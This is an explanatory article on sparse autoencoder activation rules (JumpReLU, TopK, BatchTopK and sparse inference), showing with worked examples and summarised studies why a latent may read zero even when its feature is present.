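Under JumpReLU, a zero means that the score was below the level at which keeping the latent reduces the error, on average, by exactly as much as its sparsity penalty. This condition does not depend on whether the feature was present, and the average can hide large differences between tokens. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.25. On half of the tokens that score 0.5, the other latents leave 0.7 unexplained along its direction, and on the other half they leave 0.3. Keeping the latent reduces the error by 0.45 on the first half and by 0.05 on the second. The average is exactly 0.25, so the threshold is stationary. On a token of the first kind that scores slightly less than 0.5, the latent is zero even though keeping it would have reduced the error by much more than the penalty.

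The boundary also depends on the other latents. Suppose that on tokens near the boundary, the other active latents already supply an amount h along d, because their directions overlap with it. Only θ − h is then left to explain, the gain is θ² − 2θh, and the stationary threshold becomes

θ = h + √(h² + λ).

With λ = 0.25, an overlap of h = 0.1 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.61, and h = −0.1 lowers it to 0.41. Retraining the dictionary with more latents could therefore change which inputs a latent is zero on, even if its direction and scores stayed the same.

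The toy feature from the gated SAE paper can show the influence of the training data. Assume that, on inputs without the feature, the other latents already account for the whole score, so that keeping this latent adds θ² to the error. On inputs with the feature, assume that they account for none of it, so that keeping the latent removes θ². If q is the share of inputs scoring θ that have the feature, the average gain is (2q − 1)θ². Setting this equal to λ gives the following thresholds:

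| Inputs with the feature | Price λ | Threshold θ | Zero although the feature is present | Active although the feature is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.17 | 5% | 12% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.31 | 8% | 10% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.43 | 13% | 8% |
| 20% | 1 | 1.74 | 30% | 4% |

Raising the sparsity penalty from 0 to 1 more than doubles the share of missed occurrences. Making the feature rarer in the training data more than doubles it again, even with the same penalty and the same feature strength when it occurs. If only one input in a hundred had the feature, q would stay below a quarter at every score, and the latent would never be worth keeping. The encoder would need a direction with less interference. These figures rest on crude assumptions, but the dependence on frequency is general because the condition averages over the training tokens.

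How much this matters depends on how many scores fall near θ. None of the twelve scores in the six-latent example lies between 0.4 and 0.9, so any λ from 0.16 to 0.81 produces the same zeros. If a latent's scores form two well-separated groups, one for interference and one for real occurrences, any threshold in the gap would produce nearly the same zeros. Training would not determine that threshold precisely, since p(θ) and the slope are both close to zero there, but the imprecision would be harmless. When many scores lie close to θ, a small shift in the threshold or the scores changes whether many of them become zero.

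Thresholds do not always keep up with shifts in the scores. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes JumpReLU dictionaries trained with random noise added to their scores and a penalty for straying from a target of 256 active latents. At the two highest noise levels, the dictionaries averaged 122 and 203 active latents. The paper attributes this to the noise pushing scores below the thresholds faster than the penalty could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, the number of active latents exceeded the target by 30%. In these cases, latents became zero or active because of noise unrelated to the language model.

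### The 2024 comparison on Gemma 2 9B

JumpReLU attracted interest mainly for its reconstructions. In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, gated and TopK dictionaries with about 131,000 latents each on the language model Gemma 2 9B, covering the residual stream, attention outputs and feed-forward (MLP) outputs at three depths. They reported a mild improvement: at equal L0, replacing the model's activations with JumpReLU reconstructions consistently harmed its predictions less than using gated ones, and as little as using TopK ones or slightly less.

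Five human raters judged 405 latents and found those from gated, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries similarly interpretable. The JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens, though these made up less than 0.06% of the total. Neither these results nor reconstruction error shows whether a zero is correct. A dictionary can reconstruct well even when the wrong latent carries a feature, and missing a feature's weak occurrences barely affects the error.

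### Thresholds in current releases

Google DeepMind has since used this rule for its largest public collection of dictionaries, released in December 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection, which covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each latent starts with a threshold of 0.001 and then learns its own, with ε also set to 0.001. During training, the activations have a mean squared length of 1. Afterwards, the researchers rescale the parameters to fit the model's raw activations, whose size can vary by orders of magnitude between layers, so thresholds from different layers are not directly comparable.

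The price works differently from the 2024 loss. Instead of charging λ per active latent, the penalty grows with the squared distance from a target number of active latents, L*:

λ (2/L*) (‖z‖₀ − L*)²

Going from n to n + 1 active latents on a token then changes the penalty by (2λ/L*)(2(n − L*) + 1). With a target of 50, one more latent adds 0.84λ on a token that already has 60 and subtracts 0.76λ on a token that has 40. As the formula stands, an extra latent on a token below the target therefore lowers the training loss even if it does nothing for the reconstruction. The trained dictionary still applies one fixed threshold per latent, which reflects an average over tokens with many and few active latents.

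McDougall and colleagues offer targets between 10 and 150, so users effectively choose how high the boundaries are when they choose a dictionary. A second penalty discourages latents that are active too often. In an aggressive form, it eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens. If a feature is present on 20% of tokens, a latent active on at most 10% must be zero on at least half of the feature's occurrences. Several latents may together cover the feature, but no single latent can serve as a detector for it.

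The training data varies within the collection too. For the chat versions of the models, the researchers took the dictionaries trained on the base models and trained them further on the chat models' responses to user prompts. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, training also included a Matryoshka loss, which trains each nested subset of latents to reconstruct the activation on its own and reduces absorption. Threshold values alone may therefore not explain why two dictionaries from the collection differ in their zeros.

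Other groups use the same rule with quite different settings. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopts JumpReLU for the Qwen3 models, citing its slight advantage in earlier comparisons. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, JumpReLU thresholds start at 0.5, five hundred times the value in Gemma Scope 2. Much of that difference comes from units, because *Representational Atoms* divides activations by their overall standard deviation. An activation with 4,096 entries then has a length of around 64, so a threshold of 0.5 is less than 1% of its length.

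For its synthetic data, *SynthSAEBench* sets both the initial threshold and ε to 1.0 and adjusts the sparsity penalty automatically until the dictionary reaches a target L0. With a window this wide, the reconstruction gain and the penalty no longer balance exactly at the threshold. In the one-latent case, if scores are spread evenly across the window, the stationary condition changes from θ² = λ to θ² − θε/4 = λ. For λ = 0.25 and ε = 1, that raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.64, so a latent scoring 0.6 becomes zero because of ε, which exists only to estimate a gradient. The automatic adjustment can correct for this in the average number of active latents, but not for each latent separately.

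## How TopK dictionaries zero a latent because others scored higher

ReLU, gated and JumpReLU dictionaries treat each latent separately, so a latent with the same score on two tokens is active on both or on neither. Under TopK it can be active on one and zero on the other, because it also depends on how many other latents scored higher. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) introduced the rule for images, and Gao and colleagues scaled it to language models. The rule appeals partly because researchers can set the number of active latents directly, without searching for a penalty that produces it.

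### The rule on the six latents

On each token, a TopK dictionary does the following:

1. It computes the scores of all latents.
2. It selects the k latents with the highest scores.
3. It applies ReLU to the selected scores, so a negative one becomes zero.
4. It sets every other latent to zero.

Makhzani and Frey left out the third step, so their selected units could have negative activations. The main training loss is the squared error, with no sparsity penalty. Gao and colleagues' encoder also has no bias for individual latents, so it lacks the hidden threshold of a ReLU dictionary. The cutoff is instead the k-th highest score on the token. Makhzani and Frey mention that adjusting the thresholds of ReLU units until only k remain active is one way to find the k highest scores. A TopK dictionary therefore works like a JumpReLU dictionary in which all latents share one threshold that is reset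 for each token.

With k = 2, the six-latent example changes as follows:

| Latent | Score on A | Rank on A | TopK output on A | Score on B | Rank on B | TopK output on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3 | 0 |
| Q | 1.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.3 |
| R | 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| S | 0.4 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 4 | 0 |
| T | 0.1 | 5 | 0 | −0.1 | 5 | 0 |
| U | −0.5 | 6 | 0 | −0.2 | 6 | 0 |

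The cutoff is 1.2 on token A and 0.3 on token B. Latent R scores 0.9 on both, so it is zero on A and active on B. No fixed threshold for R could produce this result. Latent Q is active on B with a score of 0.3, a third of the score that was too low for R on A.

### Crowded and sparse tokens

A reader who treats zeros as absences would make two mistakes here. On a token like A, where several latents have high scores, TopK zeroes some whose scores are clearly above zero. The reader would conclude that R's feature is missing from A and present on B, although R is the only latent whose score is the same on both. On a token like B, where fewer than k latents have high scores, TopK also keeps weak ones. The reader would treat Q as present on both tokens, although its score is three quarters lower on B.

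R's zero on A also depends on P. If P's score dropped below 0.9 and nothing else changed, R would move up to second place and become active. In a large collection of texts, P and R would tend not to be active together, at least partly because TopK limits how many latents can be active. A researcher might take this pattern for a fact about the language model.

If the latents' directions are perpendicular, each omitted latent adds the square of its score to the error, so keeping the k highest scores gives the smallest error possible with k latents on a single token. But using the same k for every token can increase the total error. Keeping R on A would reduce the error by 0.81, whereas keeping Q on B reduces it by only 0.09. TopK's total error on the two tokens is 1.33. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 also averages two active latents per token, but it keeps three on A and one on B, and its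 total error is 0.61. Gao and colleagues call using exactly k latents on every token "likely suboptimal" and would prefer to constrain only the average.

TopK does have a benefit, because it removes most of the small positive scores that ReLU keeps, and many of those are probably interference. Gao and colleagues tested this with an automated method that describes each latent by short patterns of tokens. The descriptions covered more than 1.5 times as large a share of a latent's activations in TopK dictionaries as in ReLU dictionaries of the same size and similar L0, and their precision was only slightly lower, at over 0.9 times the ReLU value. The researchers take this as evidence that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations, but the test did not measure how many genuine activations TopK also removed. In Makhzani and Frey's image experiments, classification worked slightly better when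 they kept somewhat more than k units after training, which suggests that some units just below the cutoff carried useful information.

### Outranked or not positive

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes absolute activation, where a latent's activity does not depend on the other latents, from relative activation, where it does. The paper classifies ReLU as absolute and TopK as relative. It uses the term "rank interference" for cases where an otherwise positive activation is removed because competing latents have higher scores. By the same definition of absolute activation, gated and JumpReLU dictionaries are absolute.

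A latent can therefore be zero under TopK either because other latents outranked it or because its score was not positive. In the example, R, S and T on token A and P and S on token B are zero because other latents outranked them. The other three zeros, U on A and T and U on B, have negative scores and would be zero under any of the four rules.

The SAE's output does not show which cause applies, but the cutoff helps identify it. When the cutoff is positive, any positive score below it belongs to an outranked latent. When the cutoff is zero or negative, every latent with a positive score is among the top k, so rank interference is impossible and TopK gives the same output as a plain ReLU. With k = 5, the cutoff on B is T's score of −0.1. TopK selects T, but ReLU then sets it to zero, leaving four active latents.

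How often this happens depends on k. Gao and colleagues found that the k highest scores are almost always positive for reasonable values of k, so adding the ReLU made no visible difference to training. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cutoff is often negative as k grows. Both groups worked with layer 8 of GPT-2 small, but Huang and colleagues applied their dictionaries to averages over many tokens, which probably explains some of the difference.

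Relative activation also changes the shape of the set of inputs on which a latent is active. Under ReLU, this set lies on one side of a flat boundary, so a latent that is active on two inputs is also active on every mixture of them. Zhang and colleagues point out that a TopK latent's set can consist of several separate pieces. For example, with k = 2, three latents might score 3, 0 and 1 on one input and 0, 3 and 1 on another. The third latent ranks second on both inputs, so it is active on both. Halfway between them, the scores are 1.5, 1.5 and 1, and the third latent is zero although its score is still 1. A token that combines two contexts can therefore lose a latent that is active in each context alone.

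### When the highest scores belong to the right latents

Makhzani and Frey prove that, under a certain condition, the k highest scores belong to exactly the features that are present. They assume that k features are present, that the directions have length one, and that the encoder rows equal the decoder directions. Let z₁ be the strength of the strongest feature present, z_k the strength of the weakest, and μ the largest overlap (absolute inner product) between any two directions.

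Every other feature present can lower a latent's score by at most μz₁. A latent whose feature is present therefore scores at least z_k − kμz₁. A latent whose feature is absent gets its whole score from interference, so it scores at most kμz₁. The first group is sure to rank above the second if

kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁).

Large dictionaries cannot meet this condition at the usual values of k. With k = 32 and all features equally strong, the condition requires μ to be at most 1/64, or about 0.016. But by the Welch bound, at least one pair among 12,288 directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions must overlap by 0.035 or more. Even a perfect arrangement of the directions would satisfy the condition only up to k = 14. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it assumes that all interference adds up in the worst way, so TopK may often select the right latents even when the condition fails, though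 it isn't guaranteed to.

The condition also assumes that k equals the number of features present. If five features are present and k is 2, at least three of them get a zero, no matter how well separated their directions are.

### Paraphrases and the active budget

In September 2026, Huang and colleagues tested how stable these zeros are when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. GPT-4o wrote two paraphrases of each of 150 texts, and people checked that the meaning was the same. The researchers measured sensitivity as the share of cases in which a latent active on an original text was also active on the paraphrase.

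One study trained TopK dictionaries on 10 million token activations from GPT-2 small, with widths of 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents and budgets of 32, 64 and 128 active latents. It trained each of the nine combinations of width and budget three times. It focused mainly on rare latents, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations.

| Setting | Lowest value | Middle value | Highest value |
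|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at k = 32, 64, 128, averaged over widths | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Sensitivity at width 3,072, 6,144, 12,288, averaged over k | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Quadrupling k lowered the sensitivity of rare latents by 14.8 percentage points, while quadrupling the width had little effect. Raising k also improved reconstruction, reducing the squared error at the largest width from 1.35 to 0.89. Choosing k by reconstruction error would therefore favor the setting where rare latents are least sensitive.

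Latents active on at least half of all activations were much more stable. Their sensitivity was 0.998 in the smallest dictionaries with k = 32 and 0.956 in the largest with k = 128. Latents of medium frequency were almost as fragile as rare ones in the largest dictionaries, with a sensitivity of 0.617 compared to 0.585, and after shorter training they did worse than rare latents.

The sensitivity levels are less certain than the comparisons. Rare latents in the largest dictionaries had a sensitivity of 0.585 on the 148 pairs used for most comparisons, but 0.467 on 1,712 pairs from new texts. That difference is nearly as large as the whole effect of k.

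### Distance from the cutoff

The explanation that Huang and colleagues propose is that rare latents tend to be selected with little to spare. They measure a latent's margin, which is its score minus the highest score that missed selection. In dictionaries with 12,288 latents and k = 128, latents with thin margins on the original text dropped out far more often on the paraphrase:

| Margin on the original | Dropped on the paraphrase | Mean rank on the original | Mean rank on the paraphrase |
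|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.156 | 94.1% | 120.0 | 156.3 |
| 0.156 to 0.337 | 89.6% | 104.0 | 133.4 |
| 0.337 to 0.561 | 83.0% | 87.9 | 119.5 |
| 0.561 to 0.875 | 67.7% | 71.9 | 99.2 |
| 0.875 to 1.31 | 44.7% | 56.0 | 79.7 |
| 1.31 to 2.1 | 20.3% | 40.6 | 57.3 |
| 2.1 to 4.47 | 8.0% | 25.6 | 37.7 |
| above 4.47 | 0.6% | 10.0 | 13.0 |

The ranks suggest that being outranked was not the only cause. In the fourth row, 67.7% of latents dropped out. If all of them had been outranked, each would have ranked 129th or lower on the paraphrase. The remaining third, which started with an average rank of around 72, would then have needed to average 37 or better for the overall mean to be 99.2. It is much more likely that many of the dropped latents were still among the top 128 but had scores of zero or below.

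Some of these latents may never have been active on the original. The rows add up to 37,756 cases, almost exactly 295 pairs times 128 places, so the table seems to include every selected latent, even those with non-positive scores on the original. A second statistic supports this. The researchers also calculated how often a randomly chosen dropped latent has a thinner margin than a randomly chosen retained one, and got 0.728 for this layer, where 0.5 would be chance. The rates in the table would give about 0.90, so the two results are very unlikely to cover the same set of latents. A value of 0.728 still means that margins help predict which latents are dropped, and the same statistic was between 0.747 and 0.850 at six other layers.

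Huang and colleagues define the two causes of a dropout separately, but they give no figures for the split. Their appendix reports only that a "substantial share" of the latents that left the top 128 had non-positive scores on the original text. Their individual examples are unclear for the same reason. In one, a rare latent ranked 128th on a sentence about the band BIGBANG and 155th on its paraphrase. The latent lost its place in the top 128, but it may have been zero both times.

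The size of the drop rates is also informative. The researchers approximate the change in a latent's margin by a normal distribution. With v for the average change, σ for its standard deviation and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, a latent with margin m drops out with probability

Φ(−(m + v)/σ).

If paraphrasing moved margins up as often as down, v would be zero and a latent at the cutoff would drop out half the time. For it to drop out 94% of the time, margins must fall by about 1.6 standard deviations on average. The non-positive scores probably account for some of this fall. Regression to the mean should account for more, because a latent that barely made the top 128 out of 12,288 probably did so partly because of the exact wording, and paraphrasing removes that advantage.

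The same decline appears without any competition between latents. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on a public JumpReLU dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, where the margin is the distance from the latent's own threshold. Of the latents closest to their thresholds, 61.8% dropped out, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away. The closest group had an average margin of 0.096 on the originals and −0.338 on the paraphrases. Under TopK, the margin can fall because a latent's own score falls or because its competitors' scores rise. The study does not separate the two, so it does not show how much of the dropout near the boundary comes from rank interference.

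### Why more places lowered the average

Raising k from 32 to 128 in the same dictionary could never turn an active latent off, because every latent in the top 32 is also in the top 128, on both the original and the paraphrase. So it seems odd that a larger k would make latents less reliable.

Average sensitivity can still fall as k grows, because it counts only latents that are active on the original, and a larger k adds weaker ones. Suppose that with k = 32, ten rare latents are active on the originals and eight of them stay active on the paraphrases. With k = 128, nine of those ten stay active, but twenty weaker latents are now active on the originals too, and only nine of these stay active. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% (18 of 30), although more than twice as many latents stay active and none has become less reliable.

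The newcomers also enter the selection where scores are close together. Each row of the margin table covers about 16 of the 128 places. The 16 places nearest the cutoff span only 0.156, or about 0.01 per place, while those between ranks 17 and 32 span about 2.4, or 0.15 per place. These figures are rough because the table combines many texts, but they mean that a shift of 0.1 in one score would move a latent by about ten places near rank 128 and by less than one place near rank 25. The researchers found that the gap between the last selected and the first rejected score was below 0.01 in 10% of cases at k = 32, 27% at k = 64 and 54% at k = 128, regardless of width.

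However, crowding at the cutoff cannot be the whole explanation. When Huang and colleagues increased the training data for the largest dictionaries from 200,000 to 10 million tokens, the share of such narrow gaps fell from 66.5% to 54.0%. Rare latents should then have become more stable if crowding were decisive, but their sensitivity fell from 0.793 to 0.585. And on any text where the cutoff is negative, a narrow gap there does not affect which latents are active, because ReLU sets the latents on both sides to zero.

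Each value of k also had its own newly trained dictionaries, so the latents may have changed too. Comparing only the 32 highest-ranked latents across all dictionaries would show how much of the decline comes from the weaker latents that a larger k adds.

### Training latents to keep their places

Huang and colleagues then tried to repair the problem during training. Their method, pairwise rank stabilization, adds a term to the loss that compares an original text with its paraphrase. On the paraphrase, it takes the eight scores just below the cutoff and combines them into a smooth average, B. For every latent that was active on the original and has a score s′ on the paraphrase, the term adds a cost proportional to

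max(0.01 − (s′ − B), 0).

The penalty is zero when the latent scores at least 0.01 above B. It therefore raises the scores of latents that have fallen below the latents closest to them in score on the paraphrase, and doesn't affect those that already meet the margin.

On the 148 pairs, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.585 to 0.707. The researchers had used those pairs to choose the method's settings, so the new texts are a better test. On those texts, sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555. The squared error increased by only about 1%. A cruder approach widened the gap at the cutoff on every input. It halved the share of narrow gaps, but the squared error quadrupled and sensitivity fell to 0.428.

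The gain did not carry over to every model. For a dictionary on Gemma 2 9B with k = 64, sensitivity fell from 0.647 to 0.639, while for Qwen2.5-1.5B it rose from 0.929 to 0.946. The researchers suggest that the repair can help more when scores are crowded around the cutoff, where 74% of gaps were narrow for Qwen, compared with 18.6% for Gemma. This is a guess, because it rests on three models, two of which changed very little.

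In a control test before the repair, rare latents active on one text were also active on a paraphrase of a different text in 45.2% of cases, compared with 69.0% for a paraphrase of the same text. The repair raised these figures to 50.7% and 75.5%. Most of the gain also appeared on unrelated text, and the gap grew only from 23.8 to 24.8 points, which is within the margin of error. The repair seems to have made rare latents more persistent in general, with little improvement in how well they track the meaning of a text.

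### What a dropout leaves open

A rate of 45% on unrelated texts is surprisingly high for latents that are active on at most 5% of activations. In the sensitivity test, Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens in a text, up to 64, and ran the SAE on that average instead of on individual tokens. This probably explains the high rate, because averages from different texts resemble each other much more than the activations of individual tokens do.

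Averaging also makes a latent that responds to a single word less likely to be active. Because a score is a weighted sum plus a constant, the score on the average activation equals the average of the scores on the tokens. A latent that scores 4 on one token and −0.5 on 19 others averages −0.275, so it is zero for the text as a whole despite being clearly active on one word. The dictionaries had been trained on single tokens, so the results may not show how often their latents would be zero in normal use.

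Some dropouts may also be correct. GPT-4o was instructed to use different words and a different sentence structure, so a latent for a particular word should often become zero. One of the texts calls Hillary Clinton a "former secretary of state", and its paraphrase calls her the "ex-secretary of state". A latent for the word "former" should be inactive on the paraphrase. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare latents may encode such details, and leave open whether a dropped latent means a concept has been lost.

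The researchers write that a paraphrase need not erase a representation to change the set of active latents. The TopK rule does allow this, as R shows on token A, but they did not test whether GPT-2 still represented the feature whenever its latent dropped out. Testing that would require a measurement that doesn't depend on the SAE's activation rule, such as a probe trained on GPT-2's activations.

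### Noise under a threshold and under a ranking

TopK selects latents by the order of their scores, so a shift shared by all latents mainly affects threshold rules such as JumpReLU. If all six scores fell by 0.5 on token A, TopK would still select P and Q, but JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 would zero R, whose score would fall to 0.4. A small change in one latent's score can affect TopK alone. If only Q's score fell by 0.15 on token B, JumpReLU's output would not change, because Q was already zero there. TopK would replace Q with P, making P active although its own score had not changed.

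The noise experiment in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, in which JumpReLU's L0 drifted from its target of 256, also included TopK dictionaries that kept exactly 256 latents on each token. All the dictionaries had 2,048 latents, and the experimenters trained them on a one-layer language model, with noise in both training and testing. To measure stability, they ran every token through the same dictionary twice with fresh noise. They then divided the number of latents selected both times by the number selected at least once:

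| Standard deviation of the noise | Latents kept by TopK | Overlap under TopK | Latents active under JumpReLU | Overlap under JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 256 | 0.075 | 122 | 0.263 |
| 0.368 | 256 | 0.086 | 203 | 0.320 |
| 0.223 | 256 | 0.109 | 331 | 0.553 |
| 0.135 | 256 | 0.169 | 268 | 0.719 |
| 0.050 | 256 | 0.292 | 270 | 0.709 |

Unlike JumpReLU's L0, TopK's L0 stayed at 256 by construction, even when strong noise changed almost all of the active latents. A constant L0 therefore doesn't show that the same latents stayed at zero. Two random selections of 256 latents would have an overlap of 0.067, and the TopK dictionaries' overlap was barely higher at the three highest noise levels. Even with the weakest noise, only about 116 of the 256 active latents were the same on both runs.

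The TopK ranking is sensitive to noise because neighbouring scores are very close. In a TopK dictionary trained without noise, the median gap between the last selected and the first rejected score was 0.0001, and the weakest noise in the experiment was about 500 times larger. Noise switches a JumpReLU latent on or off only if it moves that latent's own score across its threshold, but under TopK, noise in any of the other 2,047 scores can push a latent out of the top K.

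Reconstruction quality did not show how unstable the selection was. At a noise level of 0.223, the two runs shared only about 50 of 256 latents, but the TopK dictionaries still reproduced 47% of the variance in the activations, about half as much as without noise. BatchTopK, a variant that selects the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens, was even less stable at most noise levels.

The experiment exaggerates what an ordinary TopK dictionary would do. It kept one latent in eight, a far larger share than the 128 out of 12,288 in the paraphrase study, and it ranked latents by absolute value, so a large negative score also counted as high. In one of the noisy dictionaries, 24% of the selected latents had a score of zero before noise was added and were selected by chance. The training method also determined the size of the noise, and nobody matched it to the variation that rewording causes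 in a language model.

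## Changing the activation rule while keeping the dictionary

To test how much a zero depends on the activation rule, an experimenter can keep the input and the decoder directions fixed and change only how the SAE computes its activations. If a latent that was zero becomes active, the input and the directions alone did not determine the original zero.

The six-latent example already covers part of this test, with four settings: plain ReLU, an L1 penalty with λ = 1, JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5, and TopK with k = 2. Three of the twelve outputs are active under all four settings, and three are zero under all four. The other six, including R on token A and Q on token B, are active under some settings and zero under others.

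Makhzani and Frey ran an early version of this test when they kept more than k units after training and got a small gain. The weights had not changed, so the units that became active had been zero only because of the k used in training. They did not think the gain was unique to their method, and they cite earlier work in which classifiers often did better when the encoding differed from the one used to train the dictionary.

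### BatchTopK and its two definitions of zero

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, limit the number of active latents per batch instead of per token. During training, BatchTopK keeps the n × k highest scores across all n tokens in a batch and sets the rest to zero. A token can therefore have more or fewer than k active latents, as long as the batch averages k.

If tokens A and B form a batch with k = 2, they share four places:

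| Latent | Score on A | TopK output on A | BatchTopK output on A | Score on B | TopK output on B | BatchTopK output on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| R | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| S | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| T | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| U | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

R is now active on both tokens, and Q is no longer active on B. The active latents are the same as under JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5, so the total error falls from TopK's 1.33 to 0.61.

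But these zeros depend on which tokens share the batch. If A's partner were another token with the same scores as A, the four highest scores would be 3.0, 3.0, 1.2 and 1.2, and R would become zero on A. If B's partner were a copy of B, the four highest would be 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and Q would become active on B. The effect is smaller in large batches. Bussmann and colleagues used 4,096 tokens per batch, so at k = 32, 131,072 activations are kept, and swapping one token for another would hardly move the cutoff.

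After training, a fixed threshold, θ, replaces the batch-dependent rule. θ is the smallest positive activation kept in each batch, averaged over a number of batches. A latent is then zero on any token where its score is below θ. This is the JumpReLU rule with one threshold for the whole dictionary instead of one per latent.

In the example, the smallest surviving activations in the three batches are 0.9 for A with B, 1.2 for A with its copy, and 0.3 for B with its copy. Their average gives θ = 0.8. With this threshold, R is always active on A, although training set it to zero in one of the two kinds of batch that contain A. Q is always zero on B, although in training it was active when B was batched with its copy. A zero in training means that enough other scores in the batch were higher, while a zero at inference means that the score was below a fixed number. Users of the dictionary see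 the zeros produced by the threshold, which can differ from those in training even with the same weights.

With BatchTopK, Bussmann and colleagues found tokens with a single active latent and others with more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were the marker that opens a text, where the language model has had nothing to process yet. BatchTopK dictionaries reconstructed activations from GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B better than TopK dictionaries with the same average number of active latents. But Bussmann and colleagues trained each dictionary separately, so this comparison cannot show which zeros would change if only the activation rule changed.

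### Why one pass can miss the best code

The rules discussed so far all start from the encoder's scores, so moving a threshold may not help if the encoder scores a latent too low. An alternative is to keep the dictionary, discard the encoder and search directly for the sparse code that best reconstructs each activation. This is called sparse coding or sparse inference. An SAE avoids the search by training an encoder once and reusing it on every input, which is called amortised inference. The encoder may return a suboptimal code, and the amortisation gap measures how much worse that code is than the best one (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026, *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*).

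With perpendicular directions, as in the six-latent example, there is no gap, because the k highest scores already give the best code with k latents. When directions overlap, there can be one. Take three directions of length one in a plane, at 120° to each other, so that every pair has an inner product of −0.5. The activation contains feature 1 at strength 1 and feature 2 at strength 3. The encoder rows equal the decoder directions and the biases are zero:

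| Latent | True strength | Score | Score after subtracting 2.5 along direction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −2.0 | −0.75 |

Feature 2 lowers latent 1's score by 1.5, so latent 1 is zero under ReLU although its feature is present. TopK with k = 2 selects latent 1, but the ReLU step then sets it to zero. A stepwise search instead picks latent 2 first, subtracts its contribution and computes the scores again. Latent 1 now scores 0.75 and becomes active. Solving for both strengths together then gives exactly 1 and 3.

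No choice of encoder weights can solve this for every input. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that a one-pass ReLU encoder cannot recover every code exactly when there are more features than dimensions and any two features can occur together. Suppose that such an encoder could. When feature 2 occurs alone, latent 1 has to be zero, so feature 2 must not raise latent 1's score. When both features occur, latent 1 has to output feature 1's exact strength, so feature 2 must not lower the score either. The same holds for every other pair, so each latent's encoder row would have to be perpendicular to the directions of all other features. This is possible only if the feature directions are linearly independent, and a space cannot hold more independent directions than it has dimensions.

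The proof requires the SAE to recover exact strengths, and an SAE could get those wrong while getting every zero right. But a similar argument applies to the zeros if there is no limit on how much stronger one feature can be than another. If feature 2 lowers latent 1's score at all, a strong enough occurrence of feature 2 will set latent 1 to zero while feature 1 is present. If feature 2 raises the score, a strong enough occurrence will activate latent 1 while feature 1 is absent. A fixed threshold can't prevent either error.

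This is a worst-case result, so it gives little information about how often encoders fail. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier proofs that a one-pass encoder can find the right latents with high probability when the codes come from a suitable random distribution and the weights start close to the true dictionary.

### Recovering known codes

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, where each input contained exactly three features. To compare the true codes with the recovered ones, they matched each feature to a latent, correlated their strengths across inputs, and averaged the correlations.

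In their most relevant experiment, they fixed the dictionary at the true directions and varied only the encoding. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which adds a hidden layer to the encoder, reached a correlation nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder's. Starting from the SAE's activations and optimizing them separately for each input gave the highest correlation. Every method used the same correct directions, so the SAE's lower correlation must come from its encoder.

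In another experiment, the methods also had to learn the dictionary. Sparse coding, which optimizes each code separately during training too, achieved a correlation more than 10% higher than the other methods. However, its dictionary was also about 10% better than the SAE's, so the gain can't be attributed to inference alone. Optimizing the codes on the SAE's learned dictionary gave roughly the same correlation as the SAE encoder, although better inference had helped with the true directions.

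*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with up to 10,000 synthetic features. It used FISTA, an iterative method that repeats two steps for each input. FISTA first adjusts the activations to reduce the reconstruction error, then moves each one toward zero by a fixed amount, setting any that would cross zero to zero. It reached a correlation of at least 0.95 at every size with the true dictionary, but with a trained SAE's dictionary it did not meaningfully improve on the SAE's encoder, whether it started from zero or from the SAE's own activations.

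They conclude that the dictionary is the main obstacle because many of its learned directions are substantially wrong. If a latent's direction blends two features, even a perfect search can only determine how much of the blend to use, and a zero does not mean that either feature is absent. An unchanged average correlation also does not mean that the zeros stayed the same, because some could have become right while others became wrong.

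### Choosing latents one at a time

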